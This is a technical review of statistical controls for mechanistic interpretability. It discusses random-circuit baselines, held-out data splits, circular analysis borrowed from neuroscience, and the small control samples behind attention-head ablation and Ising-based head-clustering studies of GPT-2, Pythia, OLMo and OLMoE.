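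Testing edges one at a time misses the effect of removing them together. If two edges do the same job, both look unnecessary because removing either one changes nothing, but removing both breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues define a minimal circuit as one with no smaller subset that works, and a minimum circuit as the smallest working circuit in the whole network. They prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard in an MLP even for one input, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

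*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared three algorithms that produce circuits with provable properties. The fastest gave larger circuits with a weaker guarantee, while the slowest gradually approached the smallest possible size. In some runs, the intermediate algorithm's circuits matched a proven lower bound on size, so no smaller circuit could have met the same requirements.

### The random circuits did not come from a search

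Researchers or algorithms found the published circuits by trying many parts of the network and keeping those that affected the task. Shi and colleagues' random circuits were not selected this way. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the most faithful one. In a test against 100 new random circuits on the same prompts, it fails only if at least five of them are more faithful, and the chance of that is about six in a million. The researcher could correctly conclude that the circuit ranks above the 90th percentile, but would have found it by luck.

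The sufficiency test therefore shows that a circuit is not a typical random draw, but it doesn't rule out that the same search would have found something comparable in a network without the claimed structure. Testing that would require rerunning the whole search on randomised networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. Shi and colleagues conclude only that the circuits are "far from being random subnetworks". They also consider it an advantage that none of their tests requires a search over circuits. Their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card, whereas a null distribution built from repeated searches needs a new search for every draw.

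Later studies often use the same kind of control. A search that selects edges for their effect on the output is likely to beat random edges, but some searches don't. Wu and Barez (2026, *Query Circuits*) looked for circuits that explain a language model's answer to a single question instead of a whole task. On astronomy questions, a leading method needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the network, before its circuits were more faithful than randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the method's estimates of each edge's importance, and they obtained much smaller circuits by generating several candidates and keeping the best. The matching control for that procedure is the best of the same number of random circuits, because choosing among several candidates gives the search an advantage over a single random circuit.

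They also found that the usual faithfulness score is unstable on single questions because it divides by the difference between the network's performance on the original prompt and on the altered one. When that difference is small, the score can jump above 1 or below 0. On one question, the network scored −0.04 and the circuit 0.10, but the usual score gave the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and Barez's replacement penalises deviations in both directions and has a minimum of 0, which is what the circuit gets on this question. Under the usual score, a random circuit could win a comparison by overshooting the network's performance.

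*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models represent living and non-living things, compared removing its highest-ranked edges with removing random groups of edges of the same size. It then deleted the discovered circuit, reran the search on the rest of the network, and found no strong second circuit. This shows that the search doesn't return a good circuit from every large part of the network. But the rest of the network is still trained, so this control can't separate what the network learned from what its architecture would produce without training.

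In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) address two other weaknesses, the choice of prompts and the use of random circuits matched only by size. They studied how three language models learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. They chose each set of heads on one sample of prompts, tested it again on a new sample, and compared it with random heads from the same layers. Some sets failed, including six heads from a group of about twenty in the middle layers that copy the class of each example to its label. Removing those six did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The top twenty heads together carried between 64% and 92% of the effect, but no single head carried more than 5%, so Gao and Gao describe them as a population instead of naming a few essential heads.

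## Five attention heads selected on half the data and tested on the other half

A researcher who picks attention heads for their large effects can remove the selection effect by remeasuring them on new prompts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this with five heads of GPT-2 small and compared them with thousands of randomly drawn heads. The five had clearly larger effects, but this would happen in almost any network whose heads differ from one another, whether or not the selected heads work together.

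### The copying task

Each prompt contains four random words, a full stop and the first three words again. After "apple river chair stone. apple river chair", the network should continue with "stone". Huang generated 200 of these prompts and split them into a discovery half and a held-out half of 100 each before measuring any head.

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the answers right, and removing one head may lower its confidence without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct word, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The effect of head $h$ is

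$$\Delta_h = \overline{\log p}_{\text{intact}} - \overline{\log p}_{\text{without } h}$$

where the bars are averages over prompts. Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and kept the five with the largest effects on the discovery half. They were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11.

The test statistic is the average of the five effects on the held-out half. Huang compared it with 1,000 sets of five heads drawn from all 144, then with 1,000 layer-matched sets. A layer-matched set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but contains none of the selected heads, so here it contains three of the other nine heads in layer 0 and one of the other 11 in each of layers 1 and 11.

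### An ablation that removed the wrong numbers

A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to part of a network to read or change the activations there. Huang audited some existing ablation code and found that its hook was in the wrong place.

Each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers per position. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix. This is the same as computing

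$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that applies to it. To ablate a head, the code has to set $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code set 64 entries of $a$ to zero instead. Every entry of $a$ mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so this removed a little of each head and left most of the intended one in place.

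Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057. Their top fives had no head in common, which would happen 84% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated.

Statistical controls would probably not have caught this error. The faulty hook changes the same 64 entries on every prompt, so its effects may well repeat on new prompts, and the top five heads found with it could also have beaten random heads. Huang wrote software tests to check that the corrected hook zeroes exactly the requested head's output and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

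### Results on the held-out half

Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller network from the same family, with six layers and 72 heads. The ranges in brackets contain the middle 90% of control sets.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect of the selected five, in nats | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Mean effect of random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
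| Mean effect of layer-matched sets | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Monte Carlo p-value, either control | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Rank correlation of heads between halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |

An effect of 0.412 nats means that removing one of the five heads typically lowers the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of the control sets had an average effect this large, so both p-values are 1/1,001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

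The five selected heads account for about half of the total effect of all 144, so the other 139 average about 0.015 nats. The layer-matched sets, which also exclude the five, average 0.051. Heads in these layers therefore tend to have larger effects than other heads, which made the layer-matched control worth adding. The five still have much larger effects than the other heads in their layers.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

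Neuroscientists argued about the need for separate data more than a decade earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. Of these, 42% had at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing when the two were not independent. Another 14% gave too little information to judge. The distortion could be small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so they didn't conclude that all the papers with such analyses were wrong.

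One of their demonstrations shows that the timing of a data split matters. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did about as well on random numbers.

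When the researchers selected voxels from the training half alone, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for object type fell to about 75% but remained significant. The original analysis had therefore overstated the accuracy for object type and produced a false finding for the task. Huang avoided this mistake by splitting the prompts before choosing any heads.

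Selection can also distort the results for a component that really is active. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then tested for a difference between A and B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A.

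In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, five researchers with different views of the problem, later agreed that new data from the same people are enough for conclusions about those people, but that conclusions about a population need new people. By analogy, GPT-2 small is one person, Huang's held-out prompts are a second scanning session, and DistilGPT2 is a second, closely related person.

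The new prompts also closely resemble the old ones, because all 200 use the same template and pool of words. The split therefore can't show whether the five heads matter for copying in ordinary text.

### Splitting and selective inference

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, define the error that a researcher should control after a search. It is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis given that the researcher chose to test it:

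$$\Pr(\text{reject } H_0 \mid H_0 \text{ selected}) \le \alpha$$

Suppose many measurements are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and researchers test only those more than 1 away from zero. With the usual cutoff of 1.96, they would reject about 16% of the null hypotheses they test instead of the intended 5%. To get back to 5%, they would have to raise the cutoff to 2.41.

Data splitting controls this error without a new cutoff. The discovery half determines which hypothesis to test, and the held-out half is independent of that choice, so an ordinary test on it remains valid. Fithian and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. Splitting leaves less data for both the selection and the test.

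Selective inference, which Fithian and colleagues develop, uses all the data for both selection and testing, and adjusts the test for the selection, as with the cutoff of 2.41. For the single head with the largest effect, the researcher would compare its effect with the values it could have taken while still exceeding the second-largest effect. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, explain that this adjustment widens the confidence interval only slightly when the largest effect is far above the second. When the two are close, the interval becomes extremely wide. The researcher must also state the selection rule exactly, whereas splitting still works if they explored the discovery half informally.

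The problem both methods solve can be severe. Neufeld and colleagues simulated searches for the largest of many effects when none was real. Ordinary 90% confidence intervals contained the selected effect's true value less than 1% of the time.

Huang's experiment, however, had little noise to remove. The rank correlation of 0.974 means 100 prompts were enough to put the heads in nearly their final order. If the effect sizes agree as closely as the ranks, the selected heads would lose only about 3% of their lead on new prompts.

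### Why the five heads were almost certain to win

The comparison with random heads tests whether a high effect on the discovery half predicts a high effect on the held-out half. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't, so the selected five are no better than any other five. Rejecting it shows that differences between heads' effects repeat on new prompts.

The selected heads can outperform random sets even if head effects repeat only weakly from one half of the data to the other. Suppose the measured effects of 144 heads follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two halves. The top five heads from one half will then average about $4.8\rho$ standard deviations above random sets of five on the other half (a calculation, not one of Huang's results). At $\rho = 0.34$, the average result reaches the 5% level. At $\rho = 0.974$, the selected heads would be about 4.7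 standard deviations ahead, and 1,000 random sets would almost never include a better one.

Layer matching makes little difference here. Every head in a layer-matched set had a smaller effect on the discovery half than any of the selected five, since otherwise Huang would have selected it. Because the ranking is so stable, most of these heads will have smaller effects on the held-out half too.

The comparison is stricter when heads are selected on one measurement and tested on another. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* selected heads for their attention to relevant parts of an image, then tested whether redirecting that attention changed the model's answers. The ranking of heads was almost identical in two halves of the data, but none of the 12 selected sets steered the answers significantly better than layer-matched random sets (lowest p-value 0.14).

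That study also shows why a researcher needs many control sets. Its steering score is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when the heads attend to the correct picture instead of a wrong one. Individual layer-matched control sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the same heads look very effective or ineffective.

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Edward Vul raises a similar objection to significance tests in brain imaging. With enough data, most brain regions would probably show some involvement in most tasks, so we learn little from finding that a region's involvement is not zero. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends testing a proposed discovery against a model that already includes the known facts. For Huang's five heads, that model would let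 heads differ in importance and by layer, but would give no group of heads a special relationship. Random heads from the same network don't provide such a model, because the selected five can beat them just by being individually important.

### Do the heads matter only for copying?

Huang also measured the heads' effects on simple addition, with prompts such as "Q: 7+5=". GPT-2 small got none of the answers right, so accuracy couldn't fall, but the log-probability of the correct answer could. Huang defined a set's specificity as its effect on copying minus its effect on addition.

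The five heads had a specificity of 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). This implies that removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of its effect on copying. Huang then reran the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. Specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the selected heads still had a larger effect on copying than both controls (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that the evidence for task specificity in GPT-2 small is not robust.

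In DistilGPT2, specificity was 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001. But random heads are a weak control here too, because Huang chose the heads for their effect on copying, not addition. Suppose effects on the two tasks vary equally among heads, with a correlation of 0.7. Heads that are 1 nat above average on copying will then be only about 0.7 nats above average on addition, so their specificity will be about 0.3 nats above average. Heads chosen for addition would look specific to addition in the same way. New prompts don't remove this advantage, since it comes from real differences between heads. A stronger control would select five heads for a third task by the same procedure and measure their specificity to copying.

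Setting the heads to zero may also explain part of the effect on both tasks. Huang notes that these heads never output exactly zero during training. If a head adds nearly the same vector to the stream on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the words. Zeroing the head would then consistently hurt performance on any task. Replacing the head's output with its average would preserve the constant part, but Huang did not try this. *Copying Before Suppression* uses an average computed from a separate set of prompts.

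### Five separate effects

Huang computed the effect of each set by averaging the effects of its individual heads, so the experiment never removed five heads together. Two networks could give identical results even if the five heads depended on one another in one network and worked independently in the other.

Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that do the same job as each other. Copying a repeated sequence is the standard task of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small as induction heads, but neither is among Huang's five. This may be because other induction heads compensate when one is removed. Huang claims only that removing each selected head has a repeatable effect larger than that of the controls,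 not that these heads carry out induction.

Joint removal would need careful controls as well, because three of the five heads are in layer 0. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed groups of heads from language models with about a billion parameters. On one task, removing a selected group concentrated in layer 0 of OLMo lowered performance by 80.5 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1 over ten draws, so the selected group's effect was only about 1.3 standard deviations above the random average. Removing even five random early heads did serious damage because these heads process the input that all later layers use.

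## Groups of attention heads found by co-activation, then removed

Huang selected heads for their individual effects and never removed them together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that were active on the same inputs, then removed a whole group together. The search did not measure the effect of removing a head, so it could not favour groups with large effects. In four tests on ordinary transformers, removing the group did more damage than removing random heads. In a fifth test, on a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping matched known head types more closely than chance would explain, but removing the group improved the model's predictions on one measure.

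The ordinary models were Pythia 1B, with 128 heads, and OLMo 1B, with 256. The mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, also has 256 heads, but each layer has 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts. A small part of the network called a router sends each token to eight experts.

### From attention weights to groups

Xu used two batches of 2,000 inputs. In the synthetic batch, each sequence of random tokens contains a pair A B and ends with a second A, so the correct next token is B. The natural-text batch comes from Xu's earlier preprint, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), and includes only positions where the next token has already appeared in the text.

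For each input and head, Xu recorded the largest attention weight the head gave to any token. A high value means the head focused on one token. Xu then replaced each value with +1 if it was above that head's median across the batch and with −1 otherwise. Every head therefore has +1 on half of the inputs, and heads differ only in which inputs those are.

The next step fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each combination of values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ a probability

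$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

where $h_i$ reflects how often head $i$ is active and the coupling $J_{ij}$ reflects how closely heads $i$ and $j$ go together once all the other heads are taken into account. Suppose head A tends to focus when head B does, and B when C does. A and C will be correlated, but their coupling can be zero because B explains the correlation. Xu estimated the couplings with a logistic regression for each head that predicts its value from those of all the others.

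The method comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), who used it to group learned features. They recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B. They judged each group by whether its features together reproduced the geometry of a concept, and did not ablate the groups.

Finally, Xu applied spectral clustering to the absolute couplings, $|J|$. The absolute value makes sense for Bhalla and colleagues' features, because features for different days of the week belong to one concept but have negative couplings, since they are rarely active together. For attention heads, it can group two heads because they focus on opposite inputs.

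An Ising model can only account for influences it includes. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, a study of models of brain activity, points out that most of the neurons driving a recorded neuron are not recorded themselves, and finds systematic errors in the usual ways of fitting such models. In Xu's natural-text batch, an obvious influence missing from the model is the position at which Xu measured attention, which varies from 21 to 255. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token about 1/21 of its attention at position 21 and about 1/255 at position 255. Such heads would all look more focused when the text is short, even if they were unrelated.

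*Inferring structural connectivity using Ising couplings in models of neuronal networks* (Kadirvelu, Hayashi and Nasuto, 2017) compared Ising couplings with two kinds of correlation in simulated networks with known wiring. The best method depended mainly on how correlated the neurons were, and Ising couplings found the most real connections when correlations were very weak. Xu also reports that mutual information, a simpler measure of dependence between two heads, gave about twice the agreement with known head types in the two ordinary models.

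### How labels entered the search

The clustering uses no labels, but Xu used labels to choose the number of clusters. The labels came from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which had classified heads by which token they attend to, such as the first, the previous or the current one. A head belongs to a class if it gives the relevant position at least 30 times as much attention as a uniform baseline. Xu tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters and kept the number whose clusters best matched these classes. Xu measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

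Xu then chose one cluster $C$ to remove, using the score

$$\text{score}(C) = \text{purity} \times \text{isolation} \times \frac{\min(|C|,\, k_{\max})}{k_{\max}}$$

Purity is the share of the cluster's labelled heads that belong to its most common class. Isolation is the average absolute coupling inside the cluster divided by the average between the cluster and the other heads. The last factor rises with cluster size up to a cap, so the score favours larger clusters. With the cap of 30 used for OLMoE, this factor is 0.73 for a cluster of 22 heads and 0.17 for a cluster of five, so at equal purity the smaller cluster needs 4.4 times the isolation to get the same score.

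Purity is calculated only from labelled heads. Only two of the 22 heads in the OLMoE group have labels, so its purity can only be 1 or 1/2. The allowed group sizes also differed between models, and Xu set them with reference to the five-head group in OLMo 1B that became the cleanest result on synthetic text. The stated range for Pythia was 4 to 12 heads, but one of the two Pythia groups has 25 heads.

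### The five tests

Xu set the outputs of the group's heads to zero and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads. Xu calls this a closure test. It has three measures: the loss, which is the average of minus the log-probability of the correct token, the accuracy, and the logit of the correct token. For each measure,

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})}{\text{SD}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})}$$

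where $\Delta$ is the change that ablation causes. The OLMoE row covers only the subset of inputs on which Xu found the group.

| Test | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change for controls, mean ± SD | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | weak pass |
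| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | fail |

A group passes if removing it raises the loss and lowers the other two measures, with at least one z-score above about 1.8 in absolute value. In addition, at most one of the five control sets may raise the loss as much as the group does. This last condition is weak because a sixth random set would meet it a third of the time, by ranking first or second among the six.

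OLMo 1B gets only 20 of 2,000 answers right on the synthetic task, and removing the five heads reduces this to 5 correct answers. Its loss before ablation is 9.47, while guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used to build this batch would give 9.20. Removing the five heads raises the loss by 1.85, but this may reflect general disruption more than the loss of an ability to copy. Removing all 16 heads in layer 0 raised the loss slightly less, by 1.78. Xu infers that the other 11 heads contribute almost nothing or duplicate what the five do. Duplication seems more likely, because removing five of the other heads raised the loss by 0.60 on average.

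The Pythia result on natural text depends heavily on the measure. Removing nine heads lowered the logit of the correct token by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu's explanation is that later layers partly rebuild the group's contribution. The definition of the loss allows a simpler one:

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_v e^{\,\text{logit}_v} - \text{logit}_{\text{correct}}$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Subtracting 3 from every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Since the average log-probability of the correct token fell by only 0.05, most of the drop in its logit must have come with a similar drop in the logits of its main competitors. A logit z-score of −52.5 is therefore poor evidence of damage, although Xu recommends the logit as the main measure. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence.

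### Real structure whose removal lowers the loss

On natural text, the method at first found nothing in OLMoE, where the agreement between clusters and labels was only 0.006. Xu suspected that heads group differently depending on which experts process the text, and so sorted the 2,000 inputs into four subsets by their routing and fitted a separate Ising model to each. In one subset of 637 inputs, the agreement was 0.191, close to that of OLMo 1B.

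Taking the best of four subsets inflates the agreement, so Xu built a repeated-search null by dividing the inputs into four groups at random and repeating the fitting and clustering. Over ten random partitions, the best agreement had a mean of 0.085, a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. The observed value is about three standard deviations above the mean.

The random groups had about 500 inputs each, fewer than the 637 in the routing subset. Each regression estimates 256 numbers. If every head's values were independent coin flips, a regression could fit them perfectly about 70% of the time on 500 inputs, but almost never on 637 (a calculation). The fits to the random groups are therefore less stable. It is unclear which way this biases the comparison, because the full batch of 2,000 had lower agreement than the best random groups. Matching the random groups to the routing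 subsets in size would remove the problem.

The null model also removes every similarity between inputs in the same subset. If sorting the inputs by text length or difficulty raised the agreement just as much, routing would not explain the increase. Difficulty is a plausible alternative explanation, since OLMoE's loss was 4.20 on the 637 inputs and 7.65 on the others.

Removing the 22-head group lowered the loss by 0.65 on the subset where Xu found it and by 1.25 on the remaining inputs. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. Removing a circuit specific to the subset should raise the loss there and change it little elsewhere.

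A grouping can be real in this sense without the group being a circuit. The heads may all respond to the same property of the input, such as text length, but contribute separately to the output. They may also work together on something other parts of the network can do equally well, in which case removing them would change little. That alone doesn't explain the result in OLMoE, where removal had a large effect. Xu favours a third possibility, that the heads' contribution makes predictions worse on average, and they would then be active together because this contribution varies with the type of input.

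The evidence for harmful heads is mixed, however. On the 637 inputs, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, about as much as with random sets, and the logit of the correct token fell by 1.52. Xu says this logit moved in the wrong direction, but the protocol counts a fall as damage, and in the other four tests Xu treats a fall as support for the group. The group still fails because the loss also has to rise.

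A lower loss with nearly unchanged accuracy may mean that the model became less confident in its wrong answers. The models in this experiment seem prone to confident errors on natural text. OLMo 1B gets 27.8% of these predictions right but has a loss of 6.03, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is only 0.24%. Random ablations also lowered the average loss in all three models on this batch.

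The significant agreement also provides little evidence about the group of 22 heads. The agreement is between the labels and the division of all 256 heads, but Xu chose this group using a different score, and 20 of its members have no label. Testing the group against a null model would mean recording the highest selection score in each random partition.

Xu limits the conclusion to one mixture-of-experts model, one kind of text and one way of sorting inputs by routing. Xu also notes that replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros could reverse the contrast between OLMoE and the ordinary models.

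### Attention patterns that appear before or after their effect

Xu also used checkpoints from training to test whether a head's attention pattern reliably indicates what it does, grouping heads by their class at the end of training. After about 2 billion tokens, the OLMo heads that would become first-token heads gave the first token only 0.6 times the baseline attention, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 control standard deviations more than removing random heads did. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already gave the previous token 74 times the baseline attention, but removing them lowered the loss relative to controls and did not reduce accuracy.

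The verdicts for these tests rely mainly on accuracy. For OLMoE's first-token heads, Xu reports an effect at five stages of training, although the loss z-score is between −0.3 and 0.5 at four of them. The 22-head group failed under a rule that requires a clear rise in loss, and these results would be harder to classify under that rule.

### What five controls can show

If all five random sets do less damage than the group, the Monte Carlo p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With ten random partitions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. No result in the table can therefore reach the 5% level by this test, however large its z-score.

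A z-score seems to escape this limit, but only by assuming a shape for the control distribution and treating its estimated standard deviation as exact. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of a woman who tastes words, explains that z-scores exaggerate how unusual a single case is when there are fewer than 50 controls. It uses a modified t-test instead. With $n$ controls, the statistic is

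$$t = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

and researchers compare it with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, as *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with Autism* describes for samples of fewer than ten.

For the OLMo group on synthetic text, the loss z-score of 1.83 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.034 under a normal distribution but 0.085 under this test. With five controls, z has to reach 2.34 for significance at the 5% level, so Xu's threshold of 1.8 is too low even before allowing for three measures in each test. The agreement in OLMoE has a z-score of 3.05 with ten draws, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. That is fairly good evidence of structure if the null values are close to normal, but a maximum over four groups often has a long upper tail.

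The z-score of 36.4 would have a p-value near $10^{-290}$ under a normal distribution. The t-test gives about 2 in a million, which is still very small. But 36.4 is nearly meaningless as a measure of strength. Removing the group raised the loss on natural text by 1.44, less than the 1.85 that gave a z-score of only 1.83 on synthetic text. The z-scores differ so much because the controls had a standard deviation of 0.043 on natural text and 0.69 on synthetic text. If the natural-text controls had varied as much as the synthetic-text ones, the z-score would have been about 2.3. Xu also warns that the tight controls inflate this score. Five draws are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. Its 95% interval runs from 0.026 to 0.124, which corresponds to z-scores between about 60 and 13.

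These calculations assume normally distributed controls. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* warns that skewed controls raise the false positive rate considerably in samples of 20 or fewer. The results of removing random sets of heads can be very skewed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed nine random sets from the same layers of Pythia 1B. Accuracy on the synthetic task was 4.05% before removal and ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% afterwards, and Xu could not find a consistent mechanism for the large improvement. A random choice of five of those nine sets would miss the 36.05% result 44% of the time.

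*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also uses five random selections of heads at each group size, and reports 95% confidence intervals around their average. In the OLMo synthetic test, the other 11 heads in layer 0 form only 462 sets of five, so Xu could have tested them all.

When a complete count is impractical, a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random draws. Adding a few more can reduce the test's power, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains. If 2% of all random sets would match the group, the test reaches significance 68% of the time with 19 draws, 46% with 38 and 82% with 39 (again a calculation). This is because a single match rules out significance until there are 39 draws.

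### Early layers as a rival explanation

In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group. For natural text, Xu says only that the controls were random sets of the same size, and the general protocol is to draw them from all heads outside the group. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* requires layer-matched controls.

If the natural-text controls followed the general protocol, the two largest z-scores for the loss and the logit come from comparing early heads with heads drawn from all layers. All ten heads in the OLMo group are in the first two layers, where a random set of ten would have 0.9 heads on average. The nine Pythia heads are all in the first four layers, where a random set of nine would have 1.7 on average. Random early heads mattered a lot in the other OLMo experiment, so removing almost any group of early heads might do as much damage. The tight spread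 of the controls also fits this explanation, since most of their heads would be in later layers and have small effects.

Removing a single layer-0 head can also affect a model's output more than removing a head chosen on statistical grounds. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) used a statistical analysis to select head 5 in layer 3 of GPT-2, but removing it barely changed the output on a test prompt. Removing the control, head 0 in layer 0, made the output much worse. The comparison used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

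The synthetic tests avoid the layer problem but have weaker results. For Pythia, the seven layers contain 56 heads, 31 of them outside the group. If Xu followed the protocol and excluded the group's heads from the controls, any two control sets of 25 share at least 19 heads. The test then amounts to comparing the group with most of the other heads in those layers.

Xu's random sets did not come from a search either. They show how much damage it does to remove a typical set of heads, but not a tightly coupled group or one whose heads share an attention class. Since the selection score rewards purity, Xu may have found important heads through the labels even if the couplings had no connection with function. A random set matched for both layer and class would test this. Xu could also have removed every cluster in a partition instead of only the one with the highest score. If isolation is a sign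 of a working unit, removing more isolated clusters should do more damage than removing less isolated ones of the same size in the same layers.

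## Circuits rediscovered on resampled data, and why components are not independent samples

Another way to test a circuit is to repeat the search on slightly different data and see whether it returns the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this with edge attribution, a fast and widely used way of finding circuits, and often got quite different circuits from the same network. Their experiments measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. They don't show whether another network trained the same way would contain the circuit, and a researcher can't find that out by treating the 144 heads of one network as 144 independent observations.

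### From edge scores to a circuit

Edge attribution starts from a prompt $x$ and a related prompt $x'$, such as the pair of sentences about a war that began in 1973 or 1901. The exact effect of edge $e$ is

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where $Y$ measures performance, for example as a difference between two logits, and $M_e(x)$ is the activation that the edge carries on prompt $x$. The calculation takes two runs of the network per edge and prompt. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is 6.5 million runs.

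Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which $Y$ changes with each activation:

$$S(e) \approx \big(M_e(x') - M_e(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M_e}$$

The estimate is poor where $Y$ levels off. Suppose $Y$ equals an activation $a$ until $a = 1$ and then stays at 1, and that $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the related one. Swapping the activation lowers $Y$ by 1, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP scores the edge as zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The average along the whole path is 1/3, and multiplying it by −3 gives the correct effect of −1. A version that uses less compute averages the gradient at only the two endpoints, which gives −1.5.

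The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the prompts and uses the averages to select a circuit. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual greedy algorithm. It starts at the output and works backward, adding the highest-ranked edges that lead into components already included, then discards anything unconnected. A tiny change in one score near the cutoff can therefore add or remove an edge, along with others that connect to the output only through it.

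### How much the scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1, which is true of a single prompt. Averaging over 100 independent prompts divides the standard deviation by ten, so if an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the average would be accurate to about 10%. Much of the instability in the final circuits probably comes from edges whose average scores are close to the cutoff.

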